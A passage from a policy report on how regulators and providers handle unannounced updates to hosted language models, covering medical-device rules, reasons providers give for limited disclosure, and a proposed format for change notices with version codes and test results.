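| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Monitoring and documentation after sale | Binding |
| US medical devices | No new application for changes within an authorised plan | Guidance on plans final; life-cycle guidance in draft |

A plan agreed in advance suits deliberate updates, but it can't list faults that nobody expects. It also depends on the manufacturer controlling the changes. If a device relies on a hosted language model, the manufacturer can't promise to test an update that the model's provider makes without notice. To make that promise, the manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the model's version, or a copy of the weights to run itself.

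None of these rules generally requires a provider to tell the public about every change, so a provider may send a regulator up-to-date documents without telling users that anything changed.

### How much providers should disclose

Providers have rarely explained publicly why they disclose so little. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed triggers because these would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes quickly.

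Providers also have reasons beyond their own convenience for not announcing every change. Describing a new safety filter in detail could help people get around it, and announcing a security repair before it has reached every server could help attackers. Most updates are also harmless, and a customer notified of every new configuration code from OpenAI's models, for example, would soon stop reading the notices.

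These are good reasons to limit the detail and number of notices, but not to leave customers uninformed. A company that knows the date of a change can rerun its own tests that day instead of waiting for a monitor to accumulate enough evidence. It can also compare that date with the dates of its users' complaints.

Some companies already disclose more. Together AI publishes the numerical precision of the models it hosts. Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, but customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version they request.

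A provider's notice of each change could give the date, the component affected and the results on a fixed set of tests, without revealing the text of a filter or prompt. Separate version codes for the weights, harness and serving software would let customers ignore routine server changes and still learn of a new model. The provider could delay notice of an urgent security repair until the repair is complete.
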